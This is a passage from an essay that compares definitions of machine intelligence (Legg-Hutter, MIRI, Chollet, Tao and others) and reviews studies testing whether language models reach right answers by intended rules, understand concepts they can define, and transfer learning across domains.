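The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. One that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action does better. It usually repeats the most rewarding action, but it can't learn to alternate between two actions because it ignores its own last action. A version with a longer memory can learn to alternate. Neither plans, so at a playground slide where climbing brings no reward and sliding down brings sixteen times as much as resting, both will mostly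 rest at the bottom. A version that adds up the next two expected rewards will climb. The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which considers every computable environment that fits its history. No computer could run it, because no program can calculate *K* in general. Legg and Hutter leave the human score open, but they suspect that people may not score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

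### Counting the cost

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, starts from the same definition in *What is Intelligence?* and calls it optimization power. If two agents achieve their goals equally well but one needs far fewer resources, that one seems more intelligent. MIRI therefore divides optimization power by the resources used, and equates the result with what Yudkowsky calls "efficient cross-domain optimization".

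Yudkowsky explains the "cross-domain" part with bees and beavers. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do both. A person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger. Evolution shows why efficiency matters. It works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but only by trying variations in millions of living animals, whereas an engineer can reject a bad dam design on paper.

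MIRI admits that the definition is still vague, partly because there is no agreed way to weigh resources such as time, energy and computing power against each other. For example, a program that needs a warehouse of computers for one second could rank above or below one that needs a laptop for a year.

### How quickly a system learns

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thinks that success at tasks is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can achieve it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. His example of the second method is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 and trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days. Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody is born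 knowing chess, and anyone who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that could have been used to learn many other things.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, the core of his formula is:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

The full version weights each task by how much we value it and averages over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are what the system already has at the start, measured as a fraction of the shortest program that would solve the task. Experience is the total relevant new information the system receives over the steps of training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that neither the initial system nor the simplest program that performs perfectly in training would supply.

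Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.3, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the quick learner needs experience of 0.9, its ratio is 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.3. If the slow learner needs to see the same facts repeatedly before it absorbs them, its experience might be 2.9, which gives a ratio of 0.3 / (0.1 + 2.9) = 0.1 and makes the quick learner three times as intelligent on this task.

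Chollet uses an example to explain why the simplest rule may not be enough. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true and negative numbers are false, but this fails if the next case, −0.1, is true. A program that stores both examples and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right. He concludes that a learner has to keep information that seems useless now.

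The example depends on the answer he chose, since the simple rule would have won if −0.1 had been false. Chollet accepts the general point that no method of learning beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, so a learner can do well only by making assumptions that suit its world. For this reason he rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale and measures machines on problems that matter to people. To make the comparison fair, he wants tests to assume only the knowledge people are probably born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and space. He designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC on this principle.

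### One chess engine on three scales

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It does badly by all three definitions, but for different reasons.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below the agent with the simple table of rewards. If chess takes 1,000 bits to describe, even perfect play adds no more than 2^(−1000) to Deep Blue's score, whereas earning half the reward in a trivial game with a 20-bit description adds 2^(−21). Yudkowsky grants that Deep Blue was a powerful optimizer, but only of chess positions. If the rules had allowed Kasparov to win by any means, he could have pushed the computer off the table, and its program could not have represented that move. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers. He thinks a program that merely records their solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

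Different changes to Deep Blue would raise its score on different scales. If engineers got the same play from a hundredth of the computing power, it would improve only on Yudkowsky's scale, because Chollet's main formula counts information and not computation. If they added hand-written programs for 500 other games, it would rise on Legg and Hutter's scale and probably on Yudkowsky's, but stay near zero on Chollet's. If they replaced it with a program that knew only the rules and reached the same strength after 50 games, the new program would score well on Chollet's scale, though only within chess, and about the same as Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's.

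The collection of 500 programs seems to support Chollet's definition, since it would be useless for the 501st game. But an elderly surgeon who can no longer learn new procedures would have very little intelligence by his measure, even if she still operated better than anyone else and understood every step well enough to explain it. Chollet could accept this, because he distinguishes intelligence from skill, but it means that a low score on his scale is not evidence that a system understands nothing.

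Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, extends the point about engineers to language models. He argues that people do most of the work by designing the network, preparing the training data and turning every problem into one about patterns in language, which leaves only simple computations to the machine. This fairly describes how developers build the models. But schoolchildren also get most of their problems in a form that someone else prepared. We judge them by what they can do when nobody has prepared the problem, and we could judge a model in the same way.

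### Cleverness

In December 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he doubts anything like real general intelligence is within reach of current tools, but thinks that what he calls "artificial general cleverness" is becoming a reality. By this he means the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. These means may rely on chance or brute force, and may be ungrounded or fallible. They may also be impossible to interpret, or traceable to similar tricks in the training data. Tao still finds the tools useful and impressive, especially when strict checks filter out their mistakes.

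Human problem-solving would often fit the same description. One example is the puzzle of whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Someone who solves it by thinking about colours may have seen a colouring argument before, and so be using a known trick. Others may try arrangements at random until the idea comes to them, and be unable to say where it came from. Mathematicians also make mistakes, and have colleagues check their proofs.

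Tao might reply that people who find a clever trick usually also know why it works and when it would fail. He says that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but much less so in AI tools. That seems right, but then the difference lies in understanding the trick, which isn't on his list. The list could also be read as describing differences of degree. A student who applies a trick after seeing it twice has needed far fewer examples than a model that has seen it in thousands of texts, and Chollet's formula would give the student more credit for the same solution.

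Tao compares the disappointment people feel about AI to the disappointment of learning how a magic trick works. The comparison describes the feeling well, but the feeling is a poor guide to whether a system is intelligent. If Dennett is right that people are made entirely of mindless parts, a complete account of the brain might be just as disappointing, and people would be no less intelligent.

### Strange intelligence

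In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals by using information, and that it is more general when the goals and environments are more varied. But they deny that this lets us measure intelligence on a single scale. Suppose someone lists every type of task, decides how much each should count, and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Someone else could choose equally sensible weights and get a very different number for the same system.

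Legg and Hutter tried to avoid arbitrary weights by using program length. However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and they concede that changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines, but had no elegant solution.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and machine intelligence strange, because machines combine strengths and weaknesses in patterns we aren't used to. An image classifier might identify thousands of objects correctly but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters the picture in ways no person would notice. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of these images that people can't see, which counts against critics who treat such mistakes as proof that the system never learned what a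 strawberry is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that a bizarre failure doesn't by itself show that a system lacks it either. By the same reasoning, we can't infer general intelligence from a machine's high score on an IQ test.

Human abilities can look just as strange. Chollet describes studies in which people were very good at finding the shortest route through a few points. When asked for the *longest* route, they did worse than one of the simplest methods a computer could use.

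The argument against a single scale is convincing, but some systems can still be compared in generality. If one system can do everything that another can and more, it is more general however one weights the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. Language models are harder to compare with people because they do some things much better and others worse.

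The comparison with optical illusions also leaves out people's ability to correct for them. A person who sees two equal lines as unequal can measure them, and will then stop trusting her eyes in similar cases. An odd failure therefore matters more if the system can't discover or learn from it, or if the same mistake appears in many tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they claim only that a few isolated failures are not enough.

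### Can a program aim at general intelligence?

The philosopher Tim Crane thinks the whole project of artificial general intelligence rests on a mistake. Kurier's *Kann KI denken?* ("Can AI think?") reports a debate in January 2026 between Crane and his colleague Simon Rippon at the Central European University in Vienna. Crane argued that a computer program always needs a defined goal, and that general intelligence has none because it can't be reduced to any one task. He concluded that there can be no program for it. In the abstract of his talk *The Myth of Artificial General Intelligence*, Crane goes further and says that in a sense there is no such thing as intelligence, at least as a category of psychology.

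Rippon replied that developers now train such systems with feedback instead of programming them step by step, so they only need to recognise intelligent behaviour, not define it. Quillette's *Terminators and Parrots* (2025) defends a similar position and credits Turing with seeing that a practical test was better than a definition.

Feedback doesn't remove the need for a goal altogether, since reinforcement learning requires a reward and someone has to decide what earns it. But even if every program has a defined goal, Crane's argument works only if that goal limits what the program can learn to do, and this is doubtful. Developers can define the goal of pretraining a language model exactly, as a penalty for poor predictions of the next token. That definition doesn't include translation, arithmetic or writing code, yet models learned to do all of these. Evolution is an even clearer case,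 since it produced general intelligence in people without any definition of intelligence. Crane could answer that brains aren't programs and that his claim is only about intelligence through computation, but he would then need a separate reason why computation can't do what evolution did.

Legg and Hutter's formula is a different kind of reply because it is an exact goal for general intelligence. No program could calculate it, but programs could try to get closer to it. Against this reply, Crane's doubts about the concept of intelligence help him more than his argument about goals. If intelligence is not one thing, he can say that a machine with a high score has succeeded at what Legg and Hutter chose to measure, which need not be what people mean by intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with him that there may be no unified thing to measure, but they don't infer that machines can't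 be intelligent.

Crane also warned against judging by behaviour alone, as though it made no difference whether a machine thinks. Rippon answered that much of human intelligence is unconscious too, which blurs the line between thinking and simulating thought. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the bolder claim that current language models already have general intelligence. Its defenders point out that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should treat machines the same way. But we know a good deal about how people acquire their abilities. A woman who can explain a proof has not read most of what has been written about it, while a language model may have. The same explanation is therefore stronger evidence of general ability in her than in the model, unless the training text could not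 have prepared the model for the problem.

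## Whether right answers come from the right rule

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to require only knowledge that people probably have from birth. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids range from one cell to 30 by 30, with ten possible colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. The best models now solve nearly all of the original puzzles. This suggests that they can reason in general terms about objects and space, but a model could also reach the right grid by a shortcut that happens to fit the examples.

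### Two rules for one puzzle

Some clear examples come from ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023. It is a collection of easier puzzles in the same format, covering 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for 480 tests in all.

One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of the input, and a person who solved it described the rule in roughly those words. Claude Sonnet 4, given a text version, also produced the right answer, but its stated rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. It could sort colours because researchers usually give models the grids as digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. The invented rows below show how such a rule can give the right answer.

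| | Colours | Digits | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | red, red, grey, cyan, cyan | 2 2 5 8 8 | grey (5) | grey (5) |
| Second example | blue, green, magenta | 1 3 6 | green (3) | green (3) |
| Test | green, yellow, orange | 3 4 7 | yellow (4) | yellow (4) |
| A different test | magenta, blue, green | 6 1 3 | blue (1) | green (3) |

In the first row, grey occurs once and the other colours twice, so grey is the least common. In the second, every colour occurs once, so Claude's rule sorts 1, 3 and 6 and takes the 3, which is also the colour in the middle of the row, but only because the digits happen to increase from left to right. The same coincidence gives the right answer on the first test. It doesn't hold in the last row, where the two rules give different answers.

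Both rules fit the examples, and so would countless others, just as more than one formula can continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The first is right because the puzzle's designer intended it, and because it is the simplest for a solver who thinks in terms of objects and positions. Someone looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of the second, since colours have no numerical order.

### The rules that models state

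The grids alone can't show which rule a solver used, so Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked for the rule as well. They gave the 480 tests to three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, once as digits and once as images. They then classified each stated rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. They compared the models' results with the answers and rules of people who had solved the puzzles as images for the 2023 study. To check the classification, four of the researchers separately classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on about 85% on average.

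Given the puzzles as digits and set to medium reasoning effort, o3 produced the right grid in 77.1% of the tests without Python and 75.6% with it, compared with 73% for people. In the runs with Python, about 27% of o3's right grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. Gemini's share was about the same as o3's and Claude's was about 19%, though both solved fewer puzzles.

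A wrong rule can produce the right grid by luck. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, the only plausible answers were a cyan line along the top and a cyan line down the right side. o3 missed the detail that decided between them, but a guess would have been right half the time.

The published percentages imply that when o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was right about 96% of the time (264 of 275 tests). When it stated an unintended rule that also fitted all the examples, its grid was right only about 55% of the time (76 of 137). Gemini's figures are almost the same. Difficulty may explain part of the gap, since strained rules and mistakes in applying them are both more likely on hard puzzles.

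The comparison with people is less secure, partly because many of their rules are missing. Nobody collected rules from people whose grids were wrong, and about 19% of the rules behind their right grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises the human share of unintended and wrong rules from 7% to about 9%. In the very unlikely case that none of the unclassified rules was the intended one, people would have combined a right grid with the intended rule in 54% of the tests, slightly less often than o3 did (55%). People also saw colours while the models read digits, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts with digits. They reply that the claims of humanlike abstraction in models, which they dispute, are based on scores from the same digits.

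A model may also not have used the rule it stated. In more than 90% of the cases examined, the rule correctly described the model's own grid, so the two were at least connected, but a model might find the grid in some other way and then produce a rule to match. The stated rules also varied between attempts. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the tests three times. The overall rates hardly changed, but a model's rule fell into the same class on all three attempts in only about 55% of the tests, so it is a little misleading to speak of a single rule that a model uses for a puzzle.

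With images, by contrast, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule, because models that had found it often drew the grid wrong. o3, again with code, produced the right grid in 29.2% of the tests but stated the intended rule in 40.0%. Gemini's figures were 5.8% and 23.5%, and Claude's were 6.9% and 14.4%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, and about half of o3's answers contained a visual error.

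Developers have since replaced all three models, and Beger and colleagues did not try the highest reasoning settings. In a small test of a later model, GPT-5.2, they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". Its accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on the public evaluation puzzles of the original ARC, and from about 23% to 13–17% on the harder second version. The new symbols leave every intended rule unchanged, so the drop suggests that GPT-5.2 had partly relied on the digits. However, it may also have read the unusual symbols less accurately.

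### More tests for each puzzle

Three test grids may not be enough to expose a shortcut. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by finding the colour with the lowest density, meaning the fewest cells for the area it spanned. Beger and colleagues found that this rule would also have given the right answers on the puzzle's other tests, but would fail on very similar puzzles where the bottom shape was not the sparsest.

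*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds each puzzle from three parts: a layout of objects on a grid, a selector for which objects to change, and an action to apply to them. For instance, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red markers around and inside it, the selector "markers inside the rectangle", and the action "turn them green". Changing the selector to objects above some reference object would make it a puzzle about above and below. The researchers used the program to generate ConceptARC-100, a collection of 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and checked them by hand. Each puzzle has three examples and ten tests.

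They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that other researchers could repeat the work. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.5%. It scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid but only 36% on "same and different" and 33% on counting. It solved at least one of the ten tests for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

The model solved some but not all of the ten tests for about 70% of the puzzles. If it had either found a puzzle's rule and applied it without error or not found it at all, it would have solved all ten for about 63% of the puzzles and none for the rest. Shortcuts would produce mixed results within a puzzle because they work on only some grids, but careless slips would produce them too. A solver who knows the rule but has a 10% chance of getting each grid wrong will get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The scores don't show how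 much of the inconsistency comes from each source, and they don't directly measure the leading commercial models.

Results from a much smaller network give some support to the first explanation. Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC, which has about 18 million weights, from scratch on the puzzles' examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten tests for only 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%, more than any of the language models. This is what one would expect if shortcuts were the problem, because each extra example rules out some of the shortcuts that fit the first three. But more training data usually helps for other reasons too, and on Chollet's definition of intelligence the extra experience would count against the network.

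### What the puzzles have in common inside a model

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how Qwen3.5-27B represented the puzzles internally. They recorded its activations just after it read the third example, then compared puzzles in threes, such as two that recolour objects and one that moves them. If the model groups puzzles by what happens to the objects, the activations for one recolouring puzzle should usually be closer to those for the other than to those for the puzzle that moves objects. With no such grouping, this would happen half the time.

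In the layer where the grouping was clearest, it happened 73.4% of the time for puzzles with the same action, 64.5% for those with the same ConceptARC concept, and 57.7% for those with the same selector. Two recolouring puzzles therefore tended to be close together even if one was about "inside" and the other about "above". The figure for actions fell only to 71.6% when the comparison was limited to puzzles whose grids were similar in size, colours and other visual features, so visual resemblance seems to explain little of the grouping by action.

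Recolouring is also an abstraction, so the model was representing more than the appearance of the grids. But in a puzzle that says "turn the markers inside the rectangle green", finding which markers are inside is the part that tests the concept, and the model's activations reflected this choice only weakly. The model could still have represented the choice in a way the measure missed. Mondorf and colleagues also stress that they found only a correlation. They didn't edit the activations to see whether the answers changed, as researchers had done with Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

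### Defining a concept and using it

Failures on unfamiliar grids may seem less important than what a model can do with concepts it can already explain. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* and also gave a general reason to distrust exams as tests of machines.

Exams can work with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. A teacher can be fairly confident that someone who defines a haiku clearly and correctly can also recognise one.

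Mancoridis and colleagues state this more exactly. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that assigns each relevant text, such as a definition or an example, 1 if it counts the text as valid and 0 if not. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, and these form a set *F*ₕ. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that *f*\* is the only interpretation in *F*ₕ that answers them all correctly. An exam made of these questions is a valid test for people.

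Language models may hold a different set of interpretations, *F*ₗ. Suppose that people had only the two ideas about haiku just mentioned. Then "How many syllables are in the middle line?" would be a keystone by itself. A model might answer "seven" and still accept poems with nine syllables in that line. No person in the example would do both, so a question that reliably tests people's understanding would fail to test the model's. Exams written for people are sure to be valid for machines only if machines misunderstand in the same ways people do. When a model succeeds on a keystone without having the correct interpretation, Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

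To find out how common this is, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Where a model had given a correct definition, the researchers then asked it to use the concept in three ways:

- **Classifying.** The model had to say whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, so the models got roughly 27% of these yes-or-no questions wrong.
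- **Generating.** The model had to produce an example under certain conditions, such as a game in which a particular player has a dominant strategy. The models failed 40% of the time, with a range from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL.
- **Editing.** The model had to change something so that it became, or stopped being, an instance, for example by completing a haiku with a missing section. The models failed 40% of the time here too.

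In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that it did not.

A model might fail these tasks because it has a consistent but slightly wrong idea of the concept, like the person with the 5-8-5 haiku, or because it has no consistent idea at all. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an instance or a non-instance of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge what they had written. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

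The study shows convincingly that these models' definitions were a poor guide to what else they could do. It is less convincing that people are so different, since plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same items, relying instead on examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make. Some of these are persuasive, but a few examples don't establish a failure rate. The researchers considered the objection that a definition alone is too easy a test of understanding. When they also required correct answers to several classification questions, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions.

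### Newer models, harder demands

These models are now old. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the idea to ARC and tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Their work follows the Potemkin study but does not repeat the test of 32 concepts. For each of 400 original ARC puzzles, a model had to write a program for the rule, identify which of five pairs of grids obeyed it, create a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work out a possible "before" grid from an "after" grid.

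The models scored between 63% and 89% on the ordinary task of producing the test grid, but they passed all five of the new tasks for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. They passed all five for between 1% and 8% of the 50 puzzles that the researchers had made.

These drops look worse than they are, because passing five tasks is harder than passing one, even for a solver who knows the rule. If the tasks were independent, someone with an 85% chance of passing each would pass all five only 44% of the time, and someone with a 60% chance would do so 8% of the time. The classification task alone required five correct judgements in a row. Most of the models also ran on low reasoning settings to save money. For the 50 new puzzles, Beger and colleagues checked only that one of two or three team members could produce the ordinary test grid, so nobody knows how often people would pass all five tasks.

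The same study also found that models often contradicted their own rule even after writing a correct program for it. This finding is harder to explain away, because someone who can state a rule exactly should be able to check five pairs of grids against it, if only one at a time. The failure resembles GPT-4o's trouble with the rhyme and suggests that the gap between stating a rule and using it persisted in the models of 2025.

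### Does a rule have to be humanlike?

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers who study these failures may be making two mistakes. They point out that psychologists use the distinction between performance and competence to question failures as well as successes, while AI researchers mostly use it to explain away a model's successes.

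A language model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so a failure doesn't always show that the ability is missing. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, used two methods to test whether language models track grammar. They asked the model which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because a model can be sensitive to grammar and still be bad at answering questions about it.

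Unfair comparisons can have a similar effect. In one study, people outperformed language models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. The amount of computation matters too. One experimental model repeats an internal step as many times as researchers allow. It was given a sentence about glow sticks that wouldn't fit in a jar and had to fill in what was "too big". It favoured "jars" at first, then switched to "glow sticks" with more repetitions.

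The ConceptARC results contain failures of this kind. Claude scored 60.2% with digits and without code, but counting correct grids in the wrong format, such as rows with extra brackets, raises its score to 72.5%, almost the human figure. The rhyming task in the Potemkin study may be another case. Models receive words as tokens, which don't directly show how the words sound, so a model could understand what a rhyme scheme is and still be poor at finding rhymes. This explanation is much weaker for failures in game theory, and it doesn't account for a model contradicting its own program.

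Millière and Rathkopf call the second mistake mechanistic chauvinism, which means concluding that a model lacks an ability because it succeeds by a different method from ours. They imagine a model that has learned a general procedure for addition that no human uses. They would say that this model can add, but that a model with a huge table of memorised sums can't. They require only that the method be robust and general, so the modular-addition network would qualify.

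By that standard, Claude's rule for the middle colour fails, since it gives the wrong answer when the digits are out of order. Other unintended rules are harder to judge. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched a black cell in a region that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for the concept "outside". But for a closed outline, "outside" means nearly the same as "connected to the edge", and a mathematician might define it that way. The rule is still not fully general, because the middle cell of a solid three-by-three magenta square outside the outline would touch only magenta cells and stay magenta. One more test grid could therefore show whether Gemini's method was a strange but adequate version of the concept or a shortcut.

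Comparisons with people can also be unfair to machines. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. This habit can lead someone to dismiss a person's error as a slip but treat a machine's as proof that it never understood. But people got 27% of the ConceptARC grids wrong, and some of their right grids also rested on mistaken rules.

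Much of this is compatible with what Beger and colleagues wrote about ConceptARC. They say they don't regard unintended rules as incorrect, and they accept that unhumanlike methods can be valuable, for instance in finding patterns in proteins. They dispute the claim that high scores show humanlike abstraction, and Chollet did describe ARC as a measure of a humanlike form of intelligence. A model could lack that form of intelligence and still be competent in Millière and Rathkopf's sense. But the reply applies only to methods that keep working, and o3's unintended rules led to the right grid in little more than half of the tests. Most of them were probably shortcuts in the ordinary sense, not merely unhumanlike ways of doing the same thing.

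### What would settle it

The most useful tests are those on which competing rules give different answers. Programs like Mondorf's can generate as many of these as researchers need. For the middle-colour puzzle, researchers could use rows of three different colours in random order. The intended rule would always be right, while Claude's stated rule would be right only a third of the time, since the middle-sized digit is equally likely to be in any of the three places.

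Wrong answers would also help show which rule a model follows. A model that has learned the intended rule but sometimes misapplies it should make many kinds of errors, whereas one that follows the shortcut should keep giving the wrong answer the shortcut predicts, such as green for the row of magenta, blue and green. If a model stayed accurate on such grids across many puzzles, with the digits reassigned each time, it would be very hard to argue that it relied on shortcuts. It might still be using a rule unlike the one humans use, but that rule would work as well as ours in these cases.

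People should take the same tests, in both digits and colours, and state their rules for wrong answers as well as right ones. The Potemkin argument needs a similar comparison. If people who define a concept correctly fail the later tasks nearly as often as the models do, then a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in people, and the results are little evidence of a problem peculiar to machines. If they hardly ever fail, Mancoridis and colleagues are right that exams can mislead us about machines in a way that they don't about people.

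Dennett's followers could stop there, because they ask only for a rule that predicts all of a model's answers, including its mistakes. Those who agree with Block would also want to know whether the rule helps produce the answers. Mondorf and colleagues suggest shifting the model's activations on one puzzle towards those for a group of related puzzles and checking whether the answer changes to match. For example, researchers might take a puzzle that recolours everything above a line and shift the activations towards those for puzzles about "below". If the model then recoloured exactly the objects below the line, it would be using something that works like the concept. Researchers would have to repeat this for many concepts and run each test several times, since the same model often states a different kind of rule on its next attempt.

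## Whether learning in one domain carries over to another

A system can find the right rule for one kind of problem but be unable to use it for any other. People can often apply what they know about one subject to another. A plumber who studies electricity, for example, can think of voltage as pressure and current as flow. A machine that can't do this may have only separate skills, however many it has. Researchers have looked for this carry-over, which they call transfer, in small networks whose training data they control completely, and in language models, whose training data touch on almost every subject.

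### From Kepler to Newton

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict the planets' positions very accurately, but the ellipses didn't explain themselves and were no help with anything except orbits. Isaac Newton later derived them from general laws of motion and gravitation. According to his law, the force between two bodies is

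*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law applies to tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also takes Newton's step.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. The model was small by current standards, with 109 million weights, but it predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

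To find out whether the network had learned more than orbits, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned something new. Every learner has its own tendencies in choosing among the rules that fit a few examples, and researchers call these its inductive bias. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics and sees a few unexplained measurements of a planet will try to relate them to masses, distances and speeds. The researchers tested whether the network did the same:

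1. They calculated the state of each system at each moment, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In Newtonian mechanics, the state determines everything that happens next.
2. They made up a quantity that depended only on the state. An example might be twice the planet's horizontal position minus its vertical speed.
3. They trained a copy of the network on 100 values of this quantity and had it predict the values for other orbits.
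4. They repeated this for 100 made-up quantities, with a fresh copy each time.
5. They checked whether orbits in similar states received similar predictions, and compared the results with those of a simple learner that had the true states.

The network did badly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. On five samples of those predictions, the program found five different laws. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which does not include distance. A simple method that had the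 true states and the same examples led to Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

The odd formulas are a little misleading, because the program will fit some formula to any set of predictions. They are evidence that the predictions followed no simple law, but little evidence that the network had learned the cosine of a cosine. Another difficulty is that a planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so nobody could work out the force on it from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test system, which left only the distance to vary. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again got the wrong law.

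Their results for Othello complicate the earlier evidence that a network trained on lists of moves keeps track of the board. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether it gave a position the same label when the moves came in a different order. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The networks already trained on Othello tended to group positions that allowed the same next moves, and predicting legal moves had required no finer distinctions.

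This doesn't refute the earlier work, because a network can use an internal board to choose moves and still not rely on it when learning something new. Learning to predict moves also helped with another task, even if what carried over was less than a full grasp of the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to determine whether black or white had more discs, the one that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

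A smaller test involved o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data surely included Newton's law of gravitation many times. The researchers gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with numbers for ten of them, and asked for the rest. The numbers were forces, but the prompt didn't say so. Multiplying any of them by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives the same result, about 0.0212 in the published example, so a solver who tried this could fill in the rest. The models' answers were mostly poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since replaced all three models, but it is a good example of models failing to recognise a case of a law they were trained on.

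### What a shorter memory changes

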